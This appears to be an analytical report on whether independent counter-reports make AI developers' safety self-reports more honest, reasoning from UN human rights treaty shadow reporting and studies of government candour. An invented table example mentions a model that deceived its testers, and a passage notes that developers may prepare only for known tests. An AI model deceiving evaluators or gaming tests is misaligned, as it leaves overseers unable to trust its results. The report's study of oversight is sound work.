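# Does counter-reporting by outsiders make AI developers' self-reports more honest?

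## What developers report, and how treaty review pairs two reports

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) write most of the public record on the safety of their own systems. They choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and publish a summary. A self-report is an account that an organisation or government gives of its own conduct or products. A counter-report is an account of the same matter by someone independent of the self-reporter, either published or filed alongside the self-report.

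People outside AI have long asked whether counter-reports make self-reports more honest. Governments have reported on their own human rights records to the United Nations (UN) since the 1950s, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have long sent accounts that contradict or complete the official reports. Economists have studied a similar problem in tax returns and factory emissions, where they could measure honesty directly.

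### What outsiders can and cannot see

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else. Its staff have the training data, the logs and the full set of test results, and they know which tests they tried and dropped. The company also gains from a reassuring account, since customers, investors and regulators act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent inspection of AI companies to address this imbalance. Most outside assessments, according to the paper, rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers can rarely tell from these the precise conditions of a company's test, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers do sometimes show reviewers internal material, usually under private contracts, and can then influence what the reviewers examine and publish.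 Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from the inspections they propose. They also agree that many of the hidden details should stay confidential.

A self-report can mislead without a single false sentence in it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Way of misleading | Example | What an outsider needs to expose it |
|---|---|---|
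| False statement | The developer writes that the model refused every dangerous request, when it complied with 3 percent | The test results, or the means to rerun the test |
| Omission | The developer describes four evaluations and leaves out a fifth, in which the model deceived its testers | A list of every evaluation that staff ran |
| Selective testing | The developer tests the model without the software tools that customers will connect to it | Use of the model, and freedom to choose the tests |
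| Vagueness | The developer writes that it has "appropriate" safeguards | A standard precise enough for the safeguards to fail |
| Delay | The developer describes a serious fault four months after finding it | A dated record of what staff knew |
| Silence | The developer publishes nothing about a model that only its own staff use | Knowledge that the model exists |

A careful reader can spot vagueness from the published document alone, but omission and selective testing may leave no trace in it. To find them, an outsider usually needs access to such things as unredacted documents, internal data, staff or the models themselves. AI companies also adjust their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an assessment may mislead within days or weeks.

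Corporate reporting on minerals is a well-documented case of vagueness. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 United States statute, required companies to disclose each year whether certain minerals they used came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Creamer and Simmons (2020) recount in *The Proof is in the Process* that companies typically claimed in their early reports that they could not determine who controlled the mines. Those claims may well have been true, but they gave the public almost no information.

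The mining case shows why a self-report's candour should be distinguished from its accuracy. Candour is how far the report admits shortcomings. Accuracy is how far its statements are true and leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. A company that lists twenty small faults and hides a grave one looks candid if readers only count admissions, but its report is inaccurate. A company with a sound product may write an accurate report that scores low for candour because it has little to admit.

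Candour and accuracy also call for different evidence. A researcher can judge candour by reading the report and noting what it admits, but needs independent knowledge of the facts to judge accuracy. Creamer and Simmons conclude that governments' reports to treaty committees have grown more candid, though the reports' accuracy could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. A counter-report supplies some of the knowledge needed to judge accuracy, but its author can also be mistaken or partisan. If the two reports contradict each other, someone still has to work out which one is wrong, or whether both are.

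### What AI developers publish

Developers in 2026 publish four main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues for an assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given date. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. An incident report describes a particular failure after the event. Because frameworks consist mostly of promises, a counter-reporter has to ask whether the company kept them. It can try to check the factual claims that make up most of the other documents against the model or the company's records.

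The frameworks are the easiest to compare. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later, so at least eight companies that had promised a framework had not published one. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

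Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (in helping to make biological weapons, for example) at which the company would need stronger protections. Nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that the results do not understate what it can do. The other five have no stated safeguard against selective testing, where a company can truthfully publish a low score because it tested the model half-heartedly.

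The frameworks differ in how easily an outsider could check whether a company has kept to them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Significantly" is open to argument, but an outsider could design an experiment to test the rest. Amazon commits to applying "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI puts heavy emphasis on numerical benchmarks, which are easy to check, but says only that it "may utilize" them. Commitments this loose are hard to break, so a counter-reporter could rarely show that a company had violated one.

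### One treaty review, from report to report

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a treaty body, a committee of ten to twenty-three independent experts whom the member states nominate and elect. Creamer and Simmons describe how these committees work. A committee might, for example, review a government that has ratified the convention against torture but whose police beat detainees.

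The review begins with the state report, which most of the treaties require a government to submit every two to five years. The report describes the laws, court decisions and administrative measures by which the government carries out its obligations. The imaginary government writes that its criminal code forbids ill-treatment and that its courts have convicted three officers.

The committee then sends the government a list of issues, a set of questions to answer before the two sides meet. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends the list before the government writes any report, and the government's replies count as the report. This order encourages honesty because a government that could have left police custody out of its own draft must instead answer a written question about it or leave a visible gap.

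Meanwhile outsiders, usually NGOs, send the treaty body counter-reports, known as shadow reports. In the imaginary case, a lawyers' association documents forty complaints of beatings that prosecutors never investigated. The three convictions may be real, but the association has shown that the state's report left out these complaints. National human rights institutions, which are official bodies charged with monitoring rights in their own country, sometimes submit alternative reports or brief the committee in person. The UN's human rights office publishes guidelines for NGOs on taking part.

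Next, a delegation of officials usually travels to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. The government makes an opening statement, and the committee acknowledges any progress it sees. A rapporteur, the member responsible for that country, then goes through the missing information, the discrepancies between national law and the treaty, and the earlier recommendations that have not been acted on. At this point someone can ask the officials about the forty complaints, and they may answer on the spot or promise a written reply.

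After the session the committee publishes its concluding observations, which set out its criticisms and recommend specific reforms. In 1980 most members of the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, favoured commenting on individual states' reports, but a Soviet-coordinated bloc of members kept treaty bodies from judging any state until the Cold War ended. Most commentators hold that the recommendations are not legally binding, but the UN publishes them with the state reports, and domestic and regional courts sometimes cite them.

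When the imaginary government writes its next report, the committee already has the forty complaints on file and has recommended that prosecutors investigate them. Any effect on honesty should show up in this second report, because the government wrote the first before it learned what the lawyers knew.

The reporting procedure in human rights treaties relies on documents and questions. Arms control can go further. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares its stocks, international inspectors verify the declaration on site, and any member may request a challenge inspection of another member's facilities. Human rights reporting has no equivalent step and depends on people inside the country already knowing something that the government left out.

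### How outsiders got a place in the procedure

The UN first tried self-reporting with no treaty obligation and no reports from outsiders. In 1947 the General Assembly called for annual reports from member states, but so few arrived that the UN's Economic and Social Council abandoned the system five years later. In 1956 the Council tried again, asking for a report every three years. Forty-one states, half the members, responded in the first round and sixty-seven in the second, but the UN's review was perfunctory and the exercise achieved little. In July 1962 the Council invited NGOs with formal consultative status to submit their own observations, and Creamer and Simmons trace shadow reporting to that invitation.

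Three months later, Costa Rica proposed something similar for racial discrimination. Creamer and Simmons describe its draft amendment as an invitation for what people now call civil society shadow reports, and they place it in the 1965 negotiations over the racial discrimination convention. But the document, the United Nations' *Manifestations of racial prejudice and national and religious intolerance* (1962), is dated 29 October of that year, and Costa Rica meant it to amend a draft General Assembly resolution, not the convention.

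According to the United Nations' *General Assembly, 17th session, 3rd Committee: 1167th meeting* (1962), the French delegate found the amendment somewhat unnecessary because governments' own three-yearly reports were a more suitable channel. The United Nations' *General Assembly, 17th session, 3rd Committee: 1171st meeting* (1962) records that Pakistan's delegate supported a revised version, which by then the United Kingdom also backed, because it offered a way to verify progress. The Assembly's final resolution called on governments and UN agencies to report on their efforts. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's news story on the vote, *U.N. Adopts Resolution Asking Governments to Outlaw Religious Bias*, does not mention reports from outsiders.

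When states negotiated the convention, some of them said it would be unproductive to let private groups initiate proceedings. The final text combined conciliation between states, complaints by private individuals and regular self-reports to a committee. Later human rights treaties copied that model with minor changes.

### Four ways a counter-report could improve a self-report

Creamer and Simmons name four ways treaty review might improve human rights: socialising officials, learning, domestic mobilisation and developing law. They offer evidence that the conditions for each exist, but don't test whether any of them causes the improvement. They also study conduct, while this report is about the honesty of self-reports, though some of the same reasoning applies.

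The most obvious route is fear of being caught. A small model makes the conditions clearer. Let *a* be what it costs a developer to admit a shortcoming, *s* the extra penalty if someone shows that the developer hid it, and *p* the chance that someone will. Admission costs *a*. Concealment costs *p*(*a* + *s*) on average. Concealment is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *s*).

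If the extra penalty equals the loss from admitting a problem, the developer conceals it unless it expects exposure with a probability of at least one half. If the penalty is nine times that loss, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to make honesty the better choice. With no extra penalty, the developer does better by concealing unless exposure is certain. Counter-reports raise the probability of exposure, *p*, but they do little unless someone also imposes the extra penalty, *s*. Domestic regulators usually can, by fining violators. International committees have very little power to punish and must rely on persuasion and peer pressure, helped perhaps by the discomfort that some officials feel about lying. The developer acts on the *p* it expects while writing its report, so a surprise counter-report can deter only later misstatements.

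An outsider can read a self-report before publication and point out errors or gaps for the author to fix. This doesn't depend on fear, and it corrects both honest mistakes and wishful thinking in the current round instead of the next. The outsider needs early access, and the author must be willing to listen. Some national human rights institutions already contribute to their governments' reports in this way. Brundage and colleagues want companies, in turn, to be free to correct factual errors in an auditor's findings but not to shape the conclusions. Any exchange of drafts risks this kind of influence, since a reviewer who helps write the self-report becomes less independent of it.

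Self-reporters can also learn from counter-reports what a good report contains. A government may omit figures on deaths in custody because no ministry collects them. Once an NGO has published its own count, or a committee has asked for one, officials know which figures to gather. Creamer and Simmons find that more states are now able to collect and analyse such information and willing to include it. Similarly, some companies that had pleaded ignorance in their conflict-minerals reports began to trace their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify certain sources as conflict-free. Such learning improves accuracy only where ignorance was the problem, since a developer that already knows about a fault learns from a critic only how much the critic knows.

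The last route is through an informed public. NGOs and local journalists take what they learn in Geneva back into domestic politics, where voters, courts and legislators can demand a better answer. Creamer and Simmons document growth in shadow reporting and local press coverage, which fits this account. For AI developers, the corresponding audience would be users, investors, insurers and policymakers. This audience has to be able to follow the dispute and has to have something the developer wants. Such publicity is also a source of *s* where no regulator imposes a penalty.

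### Three ways it could backfire

The same incentives can push a self-reporter in the wrong direction. What follows is reasoning from those incentives, not a set of findings.

Scrutiny may lead developers to make vaguer statements. A developer might replace "the model resisted 97 percent of attacks", which critics could refute, with "the model showed strong resistance", which nobody can prove wrong. The conflict-minerals reports show that such language is easy to use even under a legal duty to disclose, although they do not show that scrutiny produced it. Vagueness also makes it harder to measure whether scrutiny has made reports more honest, because a researcher who counts only false statements will record an improvement when developers stop making precise claims.

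A second danger is that developers will disclose less. Where publication is voluntary, a developer that suffers for what it publishes can publish less, and it is most likely to cut the passages that admit weaknesses because critics quote them most. It can also refuse reviewers the access it gave them last time. In the model above, critics who treat every admission as a scandal raise *a*. If *s* is 90 and *a* rises from 10 to 40, the chance of exposure needed to make honesty the better choice rises from one in ten to about three in ten. Critics who want candour therefore have a reason to be less harsh about a fault the developer disclosed than about one they had to uncover themselves. A legal duty to publish limits how much developers can withhold, though it cannot by itself stop them from publishing only generalities.

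Developers may also shift their misstatements to claims that nobody checks. If reviewers can test only public models, a developer has reason to report carefully on those but less reason to take the same care with models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer, and they want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming, because a company that knows exactly which test is coming can prepare for that test alone. A study that compares only the checked claims before and after outside review would miss this shift, so researchers also need some measure of the claims that reviewers didn't check.

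## Did governments' reports become more candid?

Because the UN publishes governments' reports, a researcher can read them in order and see whether governments came to admit more.

In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons scored the 313 reports that governments sent to the Committee against Torture under the torture convention between 1988 and January 2012. In 2020 they extended the work to three more treaties, on civil and political rights, discrimination against women, and the rights of children. Reports under all four treaties became more candid on average, though under two of them the improvement faltered in later years. Shadow reports multiplied over part of the same period. It is much harder to say whether they caused any of the improvement, and neither article tests this directly.

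### How to score a report for candour

In the 2015 study, each report could earn marks under four headings. One of these, law, was marked from 0 to 2. A report got 0 if it described only good laws and policies, or mentioned a gap only in passing. It got 1 if it discussed a gap thoroughly, admitted that the country still lacked laws the convention requires in other areas, or acknowledged that a domestic or regional body had criticised the country's legislation. To get 2, it had to go through the legal shortcomings systematically and set out recent, current or planned reforms.

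A report gets 0 for practice if it omits what happens in practice, 1 if it gives mainly favourable or neutral information, 2 if it acknowledges a problem, and 3 if it covers the problems systematically and proposes remedies. It gets another point if it includes at least one set of relevant statistics, such as figures on deaths in custody. General figures on population or income don't count. The three marks add up to a Quality Score between 0 and 6.

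Second and later reports also receive a Responsiveness Score from 0 to 3 for how they deal with the committee's previous criticisms. A report scores 0 if it ignores them, 1 if it supplies information the committee requested, 2 if it addresses some of the criticism but mostly defends what the government already does, and 3 if it describes concrete steps on most of the committee's concerns.

Suppose that the imaginary government whose police beat detainees now files its second report. The coders read whole reports, but a short invented passage is enough to show the rules at work:

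> The criminal code has no offence of torture, so courts try officers for assault, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. Too few detainees see a doctor after arrest, because most police stations have no doctor on call. Last year 61 percent of detainees saw a doctor within a day. The Committee recommended that prosecutors investigate forty complaints of beatings. The existing complaints procedure is sufficient.

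| Heading | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 of 2 | The government explains a gap and its effect, but covers only one gap and proposes no reform |
| Practice | 2 of 3 | It admits that too few detainees see a doctor and says why, but offers no remedy |
| Statistics | 1 of 1 | It gives a relevant figure |
| Responsiveness | 2 of 3 | It acknowledges the committee's concern and defends the existing procedure |

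The passage scores 4 out of 6 for quality and 2 out of 3 for responsiveness. The 2020 study scored statistics separately, which leaves a maximum of 5 for quality, and reported each average as a share of the maximum. Scored that way, the passage would get 3 out of 5 for quality, or 0.6.

So the government earns two-thirds of the available marks without saying whether its officers beat anyone. It would earn the same marks if the true figure for doctors' visits were 20 percent. Creamer and Simmons state in their 2015 article that the score does not measure accuracy, and they add in 2020 that they have no way of knowing whether the statistics are correct. They also count admissions of quite small failings, such as too little food for prisoners or too little training for police.

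Governments can earn some marks without admitting anything. A report that praises the country's laws, describes its prisons favourably, includes one table of relevant figures and answers the committee's requests for information gets 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 3 out of 9. Part of any rise in the scores could therefore come from governments writing fuller reports without admitting anything. The average torture report scored 3.3 out of 6 for quality, well above the 2 that such a report would earn, so many governments must have admitted something.

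### Candour rose, but not everywhere

This table sets the trends from the 2020 study side by side.

| Treaty | Years scored | Admitting shortcomings | Answering earlier criticism | Giving relevant statistics | Shadow reports per state report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | 1977–2014 | Rose, then faltered | Rose, but stayed below the others | Under 10 percent of reports in 1990, more later | Grew sharply |
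| Women | 1982–2014 | Rose | Rose | Almost all reports | Grew sharply |
| Torture | 1988–2011 | Rose | Rose | Few at first, more later | Grew less |
| Children | 1992–2014 | Rose, then faltered | Rose | Almost all reports | Grew less |

Governments admitted very little in their earliest reports. The use of statistics spread mainly between about 1995 and 2005 and fluctuated afterwards. Creamer and Simmons cannot vouch for the figures but value them because critics can contest a specific number.

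The 2015 charts for torture probably overstate the rise because they add responsiveness to quality, so a first report can score at most six points and a later report nine. As later reports replace first ones, the average can climb even if governments admit no more than before. The 2020 charts avoid this problem by keeping the two scores separate. First reports on their own also improved, so the scale does not explain all of the rise.

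The records of the meetings in Geneva contain similar admissions, but also plenty of resistance. In 2010 Argentina's delegation told the children's committee that it did not deny that some domestic laws conflicted with the committee's recommendations. A Mexican delegation conceded to the women's committee that much remained to be done for women in detention. But in 2016, four decades after governments began reporting on civil and political rights, a member of the Human Rights Committee complained of the "vagueness and evasiveness" of Colombia's replies.

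### How outsiders contradicted the official account

NGOs had to work informally at first. Takata (2024), in *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities*, describes how early committee members argued over whether they could use outside information at all, with some members, mainly from Eastern bloc countries, objecting. NGOs passed material to members privately, and members were advised not to cite the documents or name the organisations when they questioned a government. NGOs won more trust in the 1980s, and in the 1990s the committees gave them an official role in the reviews. National human rights institutions gained one in the 2000s. Before that, committees had sometimes treated them as part of the government's delegation.

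The UN began reliably posting shadow reports online in about 2007, and in 2009 for the children's treaty. Creamer and Simmons divided the number of shadow reports by the number of state reports, so that an increase in reviews would not be mistaken for growing scrutiny. The ratio rose under all four treaties, most sharply for civil and political rights and for women. More of the reports came from organisations based in the country under review. Participation probably grew more than these figures show, because many local groups file joint reports as coalitions.

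Two cases show what a shadow report can add. After Ecuador sent the torture committee a report in 2009, a local organisation, the Foundation for Integral Rehabilitation of Victims of Violence, filed its own, with details of ill-treatment in detention that conflicted with the government's account. The committee raised the same inconsistencies in its concluding observations in 2010. For Argentina's 2010 review by the women's committee, a coalition of Argentine organisations reported that male prison staff were abusing women prisoners, which the government's report had scarcely mentioned.

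In both countries, outsiders put something on the public record that the government had left out or denied. We can't tell from either case whether the government was more honest the next time, because Creamer and Simmons do not describe what the following reports contained. They also do not check the NGOs' accounts against independent evidence. Several governments, including those of Armenia, China, Singapore and Thailand, have criticised the committees for relying too heavily on unverified information. Governments have an obvious interest in making this complaint, but the committees have difficulty answering it because they have no investigators of their own.

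### Did shadow reports cause the rise?

Candour and shadow reporting both increased, as one would expect if fear of exposure made governments more honest. But the scores for torture reports end in 2011, so they overlap with reliable counts of shadow reports for only about five years. The overlap is about six years for the children's treaty and eight for the other two. Creamer and Simmons find that the torture reports improved noticeably between 1994 and 2004, before those counts begin. NGOs were certainly active by then, but these data don't show how many reports they filed or against whom.

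The four treaties also show no consistent pattern. If more shadow reports led to more candour, candour should have risen most where shadow reporting grew fastest. Reports on women fit that prediction, since candour and the number of shadow reports both kept rising. Reports on civil and political rights do not, because candour faltered even though shadow reports increased sharply. Torture reports became steadily more candid with a smaller increase in shadow reports, although their candour scores stop three years before the others. Four treaties are too few to rule out an effect, particularly since governments may find some abuses harder to admit than others, but they make it unlikely that the sheer number of shadow reports explains the trend.

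First reports to the torture committee were considerably better in the 2000s than in the committee's early years. A government writing its first report under a treaty has not yet been reviewed under that treaty, so no shadow report has challenged its claims in such a review. Governments may have anticipated criticism after watching other countries' reviews, or learned from reviews under other treaties. They may equally have copied better examples. Creamer and Simmons found that a government was more likely to file a report if its neighbours had filed theirs, which suggests that governments watch one another, at least when deciding whether to report.

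In 2004 the UN's human rights office and the treaty bodies also adopted common guidelines on the form and content of reports. These might have raised later scores by making clear to officials what to include, but they can't explain the improvement in the ten years before. The torture committee also replaced vague expressions of concern with more specific recommendations. It is easier for a government to respond in detail to "train prison doctors to recognise injuries" than to general unease about prisons, so some of the gain in responsiveness may be due to the more specific recommendations.

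The simplified procedure, in which a committee sends its questions in advance, has an even more direct effect. A government that answers the questions properly will score higher for responsiveness almost automatically. The Human Rights Committee set out its version in 2010, and the General Assembly encouraged all treaty bodies to use the procedure in 2014. Creamer and Simmons themselves credit it with reinforcing the trend. But the procedure and shadow reporting aren't entirely separate explanations, because NGOs can send material to a committee before it draws up its questions, so a good shadow report may shape what the government has to answer.

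Scores may also have improved because the more sincere governments kept reporting while others dropped out. Governments had submitted 313 of the 506 torture reports due by January 2012, and the scores cover only those. Creamer and Simmons raise this explanation for the better scores of third and fourth reports. It explains the improvement in first reports less well, although the countries that filed first reports in the 2000s were different from those that filed them in 1988.

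The tone of the reviews also changed during these years. In the records for five Latin American countries, committee members were deferential during the Cold War, more direct in the 1990s, openly confrontational in some committees by the early 2000s, and more technical by the early 2010s. Torture reports improved during some of the harsher years, so confrontation did not prevent governments from admitting more, though Creamer and Simmons may be right when they argue that respectful criticism persuades officials better. The comparison between tone and report quality is loose, because the meeting records come from five countries and the scores come from all countries.

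In the 2015 article, Creamer and Simmons also used statistics to examine which governments wrote candid torture reports. None of their variables counts shadow reports. The closest substitute is whether the country had a national human rights institution, which can press a government from inside the country. Reports from countries with such an institution scored about 1.1 points higher for quality and 0.5 points higher for responsiveness. When Creamer and Simmons took account of wealth, population, democracy and other factors, and compared each country with itself over time, only the difference in responsiveness remained.

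Governments with a national institution answered the committee's criticism more fully but did not volunteer more failings. A domestic critic may mainly prevent a government from ignoring points that someone has already raised. But national institutions also help some governments to prepare their reports, so their expertise could produce the same result without any pressure. The estimates for responsiveness rest on 180 reports, and the one for democracy changes sign when new democracies are treated separately, so the exact sizes of these estimates deserve little weight.

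Creamer and Simmons do not attempt a proper test, which would compare governments whose omissions a shadow report had exposed with similar governments that had not been exposed, and then check each government's next report against independent evidence.

### Democracies, new democracies and autocracies

Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies were about as likely as democracies to submit their torture reports, after accounting for other factors. But more democratic governments were more forthcoming about their failings in those reports. The study measured democracy on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

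The scores are consistent with autocracies submitting reports that whitewash their records, but they can't establish it, because a low score could also come from a country with little to admit or an official who misunderstood the instructions. Concealment is more plausible because countries where torture was common did not write more candid reports than countries where it was rare. If all governments were equally honest, those with more torture would have more to confess and should, if anything, score higher. However, the measure of torture is crude, since it has only three levels and treats unreported torture as if it had not happened.

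New democracies were less likely to report, but their reports were the most candid. They were also much more responsive to the committee. Once Creamer and Simmons counted these countries separately, the general link between democracy and candour shrank and was no longer statistically significant, so new democracies seem to account for a good part of democracies' greater candour. A country counts as new if it now scores above 7 on the Polity scale but has been below that at some time since the Second World War or independence, so one that became democratic in the 1970s could still count as new in 2010.

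Governments that had become much more democratic within the previous year or two were especially unlikely to file on time. They may have had more urgent work, or feared that frank admissions would help their opponents. Later, a report to Geneva gives such a government a chance to break publicly with the past. Creamer and Simmons suggest that new governments are willing to expose the abuses of the regime they replaced, often with help from the civil society groups that brought them to power. Abuses are easier to admit when a predecessor is to blame, and these governments may be less frank about the conduct of their own police.

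Established democracies have less obvious reasons to use the process, because their courts, newspapers and parliaments may already expose the problems an international committee would ask about. Domestic critics may also see little need for another report. These governments can admit failings without much risk, but the committee is unlikely to be the main reason they do.

Some governments also allow individuals to bring complaints to the torture committee. Their reports scored about 1.3 points higher for quality, but the difference disappeared when Creamer and Simmons controlled for other factors. They suggest that some of these governments might admit less in case complainants use the admissions against them later. That fear would be reasonable, and it applies wherever the reader of a self-report can also punish its author.

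### What officials and committees did with the criticism

Krommendijk (2015) examined whether the treaty bodies' recommendations led to new laws, policies or other government measures in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, where one would most expect them to work. Krommendijk had also published a book on the same countries, *The Domestic Impact and Effectiveness of the Process of State Reporting*. Creamer and Simmons cite its interviews as evidence against their own optimism, because officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the reporting process.

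The interview findings are compatible with the rise in candour. An official can get better at writing reports without taking any advice on policy, and a civil servant in a wealthy democracy may find it easy to admit a problem that the national press has already covered. But the findings do weaken the idea that governments become more candid because their officials come to share the committee's standards. Creamer and Simmons inferred this partly from the improved reports, whereas the interviewers asked officials about it. The interviews covered three wealthy democracies, so they are weak evidence about countries where officials have had less practice or have more to hide.

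Criticism from Geneva reaches the public. Creamer and Simmons searched newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries for stories on the torture reviews and in ten for stories on the women's reviews. Coverage jumped in the year of a review and remained above its earlier level the year after. The articles were often critical of the government. A false statement in a report therefore carries some risk of embarrassment at home, but Creamer and Simmons did not check whether governments were more candid in countries with more coverage.

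A shadow report can raise that risk only if the committee uses it. To see whether committees do, Takata read the records of the three most recent sessions of the committees on racial discrimination, civil and political rights, and women, and counted the times a member explicitly mentioned an outside report. Earlier researchers had looked for recommendations that matched what NGOs had asked for, but Takata points out that such matches may be coincidental, since members draw on many sources. Takata's method misses a good deal, because members often refer only to "reliable sources".

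NGOs had filed reports on almost every country in those sessions, and national human rights institutions on about half. Where both had contributed, Takata found that members of the women's committee referred to the national institutions more often, while members of the other two committees referred to both about equally. The institutions had sent far fewer reports, so each one received more attention on average. Members also openly named the institutions as sources. For example, when Gambia's institution told the women's committee that the government should study family law in other mainly Muslim countries, a member put the suggestion to the delegation and named the institution.

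Members handled NGOs differently, citing the concerns of "non-governmental organizations" without naming any of them. Takata reads this as a sign that the committees rely on NGO information mainly when several organisations agree. One practical reason is that the committees have no system for checking which NGOs are reliable. National institutions have such a system, in which their international alliance assesses whether each one is independent and effective and gives an A grade to those that largely meet its standards. Naming an NGO can also expose its staff to intimidation at home.

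Preferring the accredited body has drawbacks. A national institution is part of the state, and Takata acknowledges that it may limit its criticism to what the government will tolerate. It may also lack the money to cover every subject. Local NGOs tend to have the most recent and detailed knowledge of particular abuses, as the foundation in Ecuador did, but a committee may be reluctant to rely on an alarming account from a single organisation. The deterrent effect of shadow reports may therefore depend more on whether independent groups report the same findings than on how many reports arrive.

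A counter-report can also lead to a fuller official account if the government has to answer it. In a case that the racial discrimination committee decided in 2013, Germany's national human rights institution submitted a brief, and the committee let the government respond. The government called the institution's opinions "wrong and deplorable", but also answered them with detailed arguments. The committee did not mention the brief in its reasoning.

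## The torture convention: did repeated review change conduct?

Review could improve conduct even if governments never wrote an honest report. A minister who expects questions in Geneva about beatings in police cells may order the beatings to stop and still deny that they ever happened. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) examined whether governments that went through more reviews by the torture committee came to treat people better.

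The data cover 154 states that joined the torture convention, from 1988 to 2014. The 53 states that completed at least three full cycles of report and review improved the most consistently as a group. States that never reported started with better records, but those that took part overtook them.

Creamer and Simmons measured conduct with a protection score devised by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. It covers torture and related abuses such as political killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Zero is the average across all countries and years, and the unit is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of the scores would lie between −1 and 1 if they followed a bell curve. A rise in the score means that a government is abusing people less overall, but its police may still be torturing people.

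### Why an ordinary regression misleads

Creamer and Simmons found that a government was much more likely to take part in reviews if it had a national human rights institution, let individuals complain to the committee, or had neighbours that reported. Governments like these might have treated prisoners better even without the reviews. But countries with good human rights records were no more likely to report than countries with bad ones, which counts against the simplest version of this objection.

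The usual remedy is a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It can give wrong estimates when the same country is reviewed repeatedly. For example, a government's first review might persuade it to set up a national human rights institution, which makes beatings rarer by inspecting prisons and also makes a second review more likely. Holding the institution constant wrongly excludes the improvement that the first review achieved through it, while ignoring the institution wrongly credits the second review with that improvement.

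Creamer and Simmons instead used a method from epidemiology called a marginal structural model with inverse probability weights. For each government in each year, they first estimated the probability of what actually happened, whether a review or no review. They then weighted each case by one divided by that probability, so that unexpected cases counted for more.

In an invented example of the effect, half of 200 governments have a national institution. An institution raises a government's protection score by 1.0, and a review raises it by 0.2. Governments with an institution have an 80 percent chance of a review, and the others have a 20 percent chance.

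| Group | Governments | Score | Chance of this outcome | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution, review | 80 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Institution, no review | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| No institution, review | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| No institution, no review | 80 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 |

Without weights, reviewed governments average 1.0 and the rest average 0.2. Review seems to add 0.8, four times its true effect, because most reviewed governments also had an institution. With weights, each group counts as 100 governments, the averages become 0.7 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.2, the true effect.

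An ordinary regression could also handle this one-round example. Weighting is more useful over several rounds because it balances the groups at each review without holding the institution constant when the researcher compares outcomes. The estimated effect of the first review therefore includes the effect of any institution it brought about. To weight a whole history, the researcher multiplies the probabilities. A government with a 0.5 chance of its first review and a 0.8 chance of its second had a 0.4 chance of having both, so its weight is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Creamer and Simmons used a scaled version of these weights that averages about 1 and limits the influence of very unusual cases.

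Creamer and Simmons estimated the probabilities from each country's wealth, population, level of democracy, openness with economic data, treaty commitments, earlier protection score and history of reviews, among other things. The weights can balance only the factors they measured. A justice minister determined to stop torture may both get the report written and discipline the police, and no variable directly measures that determination. They acknowledge this limit, and tried to capture political will through observable signs, such as the number of human rights treaties a government had ratified.

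### One more review, and a better score

Creamer and Simmons looked at protection scores two years after each review, since laws and police habits rarely change immediately. The estimated effect of a single review was 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and in other versions of the model the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

A country's history of reviews mattered more. A government that went through one additional cycle had a score about 0.235 higher, on average, than one that did not. If additional reviews made no difference and the model's assumptions were right, a result this strong would occur less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). Creamer and Simmons had expected the effect to build up because each cycle makes it more embarrassing for a government to break its promises, and because the committee's recommendations become more detailed as its members learn about the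 country.

The paper compares its estimate of 0.235 with two episodes of political change. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the leadership of the military and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution brought an opposition candidate to power. These comparisons make the estimate harder to believe, because it would be surprising if one more round of reports and questions did more to curb abuse than the Orange Revolution did in its first year.

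Argentina is also an awkward benchmark because the torture committee published its conclusions on the country in November 2004, so the improvement that Creamer and Simmons associate with Kirchner also followed a review. When a reforming president and a review come at about the same time, the weights can separate their effects only if the measured variables capture the president's intentions.

Governments that go through review might have scored somewhat higher anyway, for reasons the model misses. Creamer and Simmons also calculated how large this hidden advantage would have to be to undermine the result. The effect of an additional review is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level once the advantage reaches about 0.1. At the looser 10 percent level, the effect is still significant with an advantage of 0.16. The article describes 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect,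 but it is about 43 percent of 0.235.

Creamer and Simmons conclude that hidden factors are unlikely to change their finding much. That seems too confident. An advantage of 0.1 is only a little more than half of Ukraine's gain in a single year, and governments that keep returning for review could well be more willing to reform than the others, by enough to explain an advantage of that size. If so, the evidence would be too weak to tell whether review helps.

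### What the result can say about shadow reports

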